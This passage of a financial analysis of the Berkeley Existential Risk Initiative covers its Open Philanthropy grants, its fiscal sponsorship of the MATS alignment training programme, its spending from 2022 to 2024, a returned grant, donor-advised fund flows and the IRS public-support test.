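| of which grants | $10,010 | $54,600 |

Across both programmes, BERI spent an average of about $67,000 on each of the 37 groups in 2023. The trial programme accounted for only 9% of that spending, so trial groups must have received much less than main ones unless there were very few of them.

Spending on trials fell by 11% in 2024, even though Open Philanthropy had given $70,000 for that year's cohort, equal to more than a third of the programme's 2024 cost. Open Philanthropy said only that BERI would use the money to increase the size of the cohort, so BERI may have supported more groups with less money each. It could also have spent part of the grant in 2025, or moved successful trial groups into the main programme.

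### AI risk standards and smaller grants

In February 2024 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $713,000 to develop risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards. This followed a grant in April 2022. Open Philanthropy also made a grant to CLTC for related work.

On this project, BERI seems to have employed a researcher as well as providing support. Its highest-paid employee in 2022, 2023 and 2024 was a senior policy analyst, whose pay and benefits came to $231,045 in 2024, compared with $160,308 for Bernath. The analyst's title fits the standards work, and the $713,000 would cover about three years at that rate. The university received separate funding for its part of the project.

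Open Philanthropy's later grants for single labs were smaller. It gave $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which studies how people and AI systems interact. Around early 2025, it gave BERI about $59,400 for the InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the university itself received a $775,000 grant for the same lab, about 13 times as much.

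The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants after July 2017, except those for MATS. It also omits the April 2022 standards grant, whose amount is missing from the later announcement.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| January 2019 | $250,000 | CHAI engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | CHAI |
| January 2020 | $150,000 | General support and new collaborations |
| After January 2020 | $100,000 | General support |
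| March 2021 | $210,000 | SERI stipends |
| June 2022 | $400,000 | SERI summer fellowship |
| February 2024 | $713,000 | AI risk frameworks and standards |
| For 2024 | $70,000 | Larger collaboration cohort |
| 2024 | $70,000 | Dataset for research on scalable oversight |
| After March 2024 | $30,000 | Algorithmic Alignment Group |
| Around early 2025 | about $59,400 | InterACT Lab |

These come to about $2.76 million. The dataset was for research on supervising AI systems as they become more capable. Only $150,000 of the total was for BERI in general or for its choice of new groups, or $320,000 counting the $70,000 for the cohort and Open Philanthropy's $100,000 grant for services to university groups. In most cases, Open Philanthropy chose the group it wanted to help and supported it through BERI.

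Much of this money reached BERI under another funder's name. Grantable lists only $307,000 from Good Ventures between 2020 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is the only funder it lists for 2022 that gave enough to include the $400,000 for SERI. At least some of the $12.9 million that BERI received through that foundation therefore probably came from Open Philanthropy rather than Tallinn.

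### Did the help make a difference?

In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 collaborations, and got 28 anonymous responses. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it. They said another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort.

For the remaining 11% or so of projects, BERI made little difference or respondents gave no clear answer. Of the 23 people who answered a question about whether BERI had made projects slower or more difficult, 22 said it never had, and one said it had for 20% of projects.

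Commenters mostly praised BERI for being fast, flexible and easy to work with. One person doubted that they could have set up their organisation without it. Another said BERI's advice was good about 90% of the time but that they should sometimes have followed their own intuition. A third had lost BERI's support after leaving an organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate BERI's effect. BERI deliberately favoured people it had helped recently when choosing whom to ask, and fewer than half replied. Satisfied people may have been more likely to respond, and it's hard to know what would have happened without help. The averages also give each respondent equal weight, however many projects they had, and count a food order the same as a year of an engineer's time. They don't show whether the 35% included the expensive projects.

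## Training programmes and the larger budgets of 2022 to 2026

The ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) training programme, one of BERI's collaborations, grew to account for 54% of BERI's spending in 2023.

### How MATS grew out of SERI

MATS began as a joint project with SERI, the Stanford group whose summer research fellowship BERI also paid for. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 for a two-month programme in which students would research AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) under a mentor. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for a second cohort. By then the plan also included talks, workshops and introductions to alignment researchers in Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

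MATS reported on its Manifund fundraising page, *MATS Funding*, that it had run five cohorts in two years and grown from 30 scholars and 5 mentors to 60 scholars and 15 mentors. It put the cost at about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time, or $2.1 million for a cohort of 60. Adding one more scholar cost less, at $22,400 in the winter of 2023–24, presumably because MATS was already paying for the office and events.

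BERI's other training work was smaller. Besides the SERI fellowship, it handled money for a London branch of MATS, and in 2024 it received $10,320 for people who had finished the programme.

### BERI's legal role

BERI was MATS's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and spent money for a programme that had no charity of its own. MATS's *Financial Transparency* confirms the arrangement and dates it to before 2024.

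MATS was financially part of BERI, whose 2023 return on Siviq lists it as one of BERI's three programmes. Its co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were full-time BERI employees. They cost $155,465 and $143,237 with benefits, slightly more than the $141,933 for Bernath, who ran the whole charity.

Open Philanthropy described the arrangement differently. Until June 2023 it called MATS a collaboration between BERI and SERI, and in November 2023 it called the programme BERI's "collaboration with AI Safety Support", a separate charity. These descriptions are compatible, because a fiscal sponsor can run a programme jointly with another organisation. But AI Safety Support also received its own money for MATS, so BERI's accounts never included all of the programme's funding.

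| Cohort | To BERI | To AI Safety Support |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | $195,000 | none listed |
| Second | $1,008,127 | none listed |
| Third | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| Fourth | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
| Winter 2023–24 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 |
| Total | $6,320,705 | $3,511,471 |

All of these grants came from Open Philanthropy. The last one to BERI, which Good Ventures lists as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, probably covered more than one cohort. MATS mentioned on Manifund that Open Philanthropy had recently funded a year of its running costs.

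AI Safety Support received 36% of the money overall, but for the fourth cohort it received almost three times as much as BERI. Year-to-year changes in BERI's MATS spending may therefore reflect which charity got the grant as well as the programme's size.

### How MATS left

MATS Research, the new charity, filed only a Form 990-N for 2023, a short notice for organisations that normally take in $50,000 or less. Its sponsors still held the main budget that year.

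In 2024 BERI began transferring money to MATS. MATS lists four payments from BERI between 29 January and 3 June: $1,000, $499,000, $500,000 and $500,000. These total $1,500,000, while BERI's 2024 return on Siviq lists $1,521,400. Neither list explains the difference of $21,400, which is too small to matter much. BERI paid another $450,000 on 5 March 2025.

MATS spending stayed in BERI's accounts for longer than MATS's description of the separation suggests. BERI reported $3.22 million of it in 2024, or 43% of its expenses. Excluding grants, BERI spent $1.59 million on running the programme after the sponsorship had supposedly ended. Some of that was probably for the winter cohort.

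BERI's expenses were highest in 2024, at $7.57 million, but this included $1.52 million it gave to MATS Research, which MATS would then spend and report again. Excluding that transfer and the grants BERI returned in 2023 and 2024, its spending fell by about 8%, from $6.56 million in 2023 to $6.03 million in 2024.

Open Philanthropy also moved its money, giving $3,382,029 directly to MATS Research in June 2024, according to its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. BERI's gifts fell by $1.93 million that year, and the loss of these grants is the most obvious explanation.

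### Where the money went from 2022 to 2024

The 2022 figures come from Intellispect and the later ones from Siviq.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gifts and grants received | $6,787,681 | $6,874,811 | $4,943,622 |
| Programme service revenue | $0 | $279,826 | $673,250 |
| Grants paid | $515,920 | $847,312 | $2,541,655 |
| Pay and benefits | $948,456 | $2,106,538 | $1,513,517 |
| Contractors and similar services | $1,018,204 | $910,289 | $1,253,006 |
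| Travel | $323,968 | $1,573,815 | $1,195,984 |
| Rent and other occupancy costs | $108,768 | $434,406 | $264,532 |
| Grants returned to funders | none listed | $389,745 | $16,509 |
| All other costs | $519,378 | $690,383 | $780,258 |

Spending on travel rose almost fivefold in 2023 and spending on rent fourfold. MATS probably accounts for much of the increase, since it gave scholars housing and office space. The exact share is hard to determine because BERI reported its 2022 spending on MATS and university groups together, under a single collaborations programme.

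Payroll fell by 28% in 2024, although the number of employees listed on the return rose from 30 to 36. The return counts everyone employed at any point in the year, including people who left.

BERI's reported compensation for "current officers, directors, trustees, and key employees" rose from $123,345 in 2022 to $978,594 in 2023. The 2023 figure exactly matches the combined pay and benefits of the six employees BERI named that year, including two machine learning engineers and the policy analyst. Bernath was the only paid officer among them, so the increase does not mean that leaders' pay rose eightfold.

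Grants tripled in 2024, mostly because of the transfer to MATS. BERI also gave $250,000 each to Stanford and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. If BERI recorded the MATS transfer under MATS, only its main university programme had enough grant money to include these two grants, so BERI seems to have counted the grant to the association as a university collaboration. Without the two grants, the programme still grew by 43% that year, so most of its growth did not come from money it passed on to other organisations.

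BERI labelled these two grants and the one to MATS "sub grant award". The term usually means that a charity is passing on part of a grant it received, but the return doesn't identify the original funder.

BERI sent another $286,000 abroad. Organisations in Europe received $220,000 of it, and 62 people in four regions shared the remaining $66,000, about $1,000 each. BERI described at least some of these payments as prizes.

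Programme service revenue, the money a charity earns by providing services, made up 12% of BERI's revenue in 2024. At the end of that year others owed BERI $391,591, up from $53,197 a year earlier, so BERI may not yet have collected much of what it had billed. A note in the returns about a "program fee for service" describes what BERI paid to contractors, not this income.

BERI's $1.81 million deficit in 2024 came entirely out of donor-restricted funds, which fell by $2.0 million while unrestricted funds rose by $194,343. This fits the timing of Open Philanthropy's last MATS grant, which it awarded in November 2023, too late for BERI to spend much of it that year.

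### The $389,745 that BERI returned

In 2023, BERI recorded a $389,745 "return of grant funds" as a management cost, and this made up more than half of that year's $742,769 in management costs. Including it raises management's share of BERI's 2023 spending from 5%, the same as in 2024, to 11%, and makes BERI look much less efficient than it was.

The return doesn't include the recipient's name. It may have been FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 and whose bankruptcy estate tried to recover money from grantees. BERI had received $100,000 from the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry. BERI later announced on the forum that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings.

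The $389,745 may not have been FTX money. The known FTX grant is only about a quarter of that amount, and charities also return grants for ordinary reasons, such as a cancelled project. BERI may have recorded the expense in 2023 and paid it in 2024, since its unpaid bills rose by $651,251 during 2023. The recipient remains unidentified.

### How donor-advised funds hide the giver

Grantable traces $19.6 million in giving to BERI for 2020 to 2024. Four charities that pass on other people's money gave 96% of it: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($12.9 million), Founders Pledge ($3.2 million), National Philanthropic Trust ($2.0 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($0.8 million).

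These charities name BERI in their returns but not the donors who recommended the grants, and the purposes they list are seldom informative. The Silicon Valley foundation listed "Public Safety" as the purpose in all five of its entries for BERI. National Philanthropic Trust used "Human Services" for two years and then "Education". Founders Pledge usually named the research groups that its gifts were for.

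While BERI sponsored MATS, one donor on Manifund wanted to support MATS from a donor-advised fund and eventually worked out that the money could go to BERI with a mention of MATS. In tax returns, that gift would look like support for BERI from the fund's host.

Some of the money can be traced because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. MATS lists $3,000,000 and $382,029 from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, through the Silicon Valley foundation in 2024. The two amounts add up to exactly the June 2024 grant, so Open Philanthropy was using that foundation to fund MATS by then.

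It had probably done the same for BERI. The foundation gave BERI $4,807,310 in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's two rounds of MATS grants to BERI that year total $3,070,310. The difference is exactly $1,737,000. Both totals end in 310, a match that would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Good Ventures paid BERI $237,000 for MATS directly in 2024, and if that was part of the November 2023 award, the foundation's share was $2,833,310.

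The foundation's name alone doesn't show that the money came from Open Philanthropy. SFF also gave MATS $289,000 through the foundation in 2025, so the remaining $1,737,000 could have come from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy or somebody else.

### The public-support test

A US charity like BERI has to show that it depends on the public rather than on a few private donors. Otherwise the IRS may treat it as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The usual test is whether at least one third of its support over five years was public.

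For 2020 to 2024, BERI reported $24,298,722 in gifts. It subtracted $2,674,061, the amount by which large donors' gifts exceeded the 2% limit, to get $21,624,661 of public support. Its total support, including investment and other income, was $24,596,942, so the public share was 87.9%, far above the threshold.

BERI's $24.3 million in "gifts" includes $953,076 of programme service revenue, which should be left out of this test. This small mistake was in BERI's favour, but correcting it still gives about 87%.

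Most money from donor-advised funds is exempt from the 2% limit because the host has the final say over it and therefore counts as the giver. Gifts from a publicly supported host are exempt because its money has already come from the public. The limit still applies to money that a donor has earmarked for a particular charity, which the IRS treats as coming from that donor. A non-binding recommendation does not count as earmarking.

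BERI almost certainly applied the limit only to Founders Pledge. Two per cent of BERI's total support is $491,939. If one donor was responsible for the whole excess, that donor gave $3,166,000, which is exactly the total of Founders Pledge's gifts from 2021 to 2024. It is unclear why BERI treated Founders Pledge differently from the other intermediaries, or why it left out the $20,000 that Founders Pledge gave in 2020.

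No individual or private foundation therefore gave BERI more than $491,939 directly in those five years, and anyone who gave more used an intermediary.

The result depends heavily on this rule. If BERI had also capped the Silicon Valley foundation as a single donor, its public support would have been about 37%. Capping National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable as well would have brought it to 30%, below the one-third threshold. This test is too harsh, because each host combines gifts from different people, and a charity with between 10% and one third public support can still qualify on other evidence. But the 87.9% mainly reflects how donors sent their money, and is not good evidence that BERI had a broad base of supporters.

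### BERI in 2025 and 2026

Elizabeth Cooper has succeeded Bernath as executive director. She was BERI's deputy director while visiting Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from March 2024, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*. Bernath signed the 2023 return as executive director on 11 November 2024. The 2024 return lists both as executive director but only Cooper as principal officer, so the handover probably happened in late 2024 or in 2025. BERI paid Cooper $129,655 in 2024, including benefits.

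On its 2026 home page, BERI advertises fiscal sponsorship alongside university collaborations. It offers financial management, human resources, grant administration and help with legal compliance, in effect the same support it once gave MATS. The page doesn't list a price. Sponsors commonly keep a percentage of a project's income, but it is unclear whether BERI does, or whether its programme service revenue comes from such fees.

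BERI says it has supported more than 150 groups and projects and over 550 people. Elsewhere on the same page, it puts the number of groups and projects at over 115 in one place and over 105 in another, probably because it updated some parts and not others. These are running totals, so they can't be compared with the 37 university groups it was working with in January 2024.

BERI also claims to have spent more than $33 million on programmes since 2017, which is plausible. Its expenses through 2024 were $31.2 million, of which at most $30.1 million went on programmes, so it would need to have spent at least $2.9 million on them since then. That would be modest compared with the $7.1 million it spent on programmes in 2024 alone, though the actual total could be well above $33 million. The total also includes money that BERI passed on, such as Tallinn's grants and the transfer to MATS.

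There is no return for 2025, so the $450,000 payment to MATS in March 2025 is one of the few transactions that year with a known date and amount. It equals about a tenth of BERI's net assets at the end of 2024. MATS received $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice BERI's highest annual revenue.
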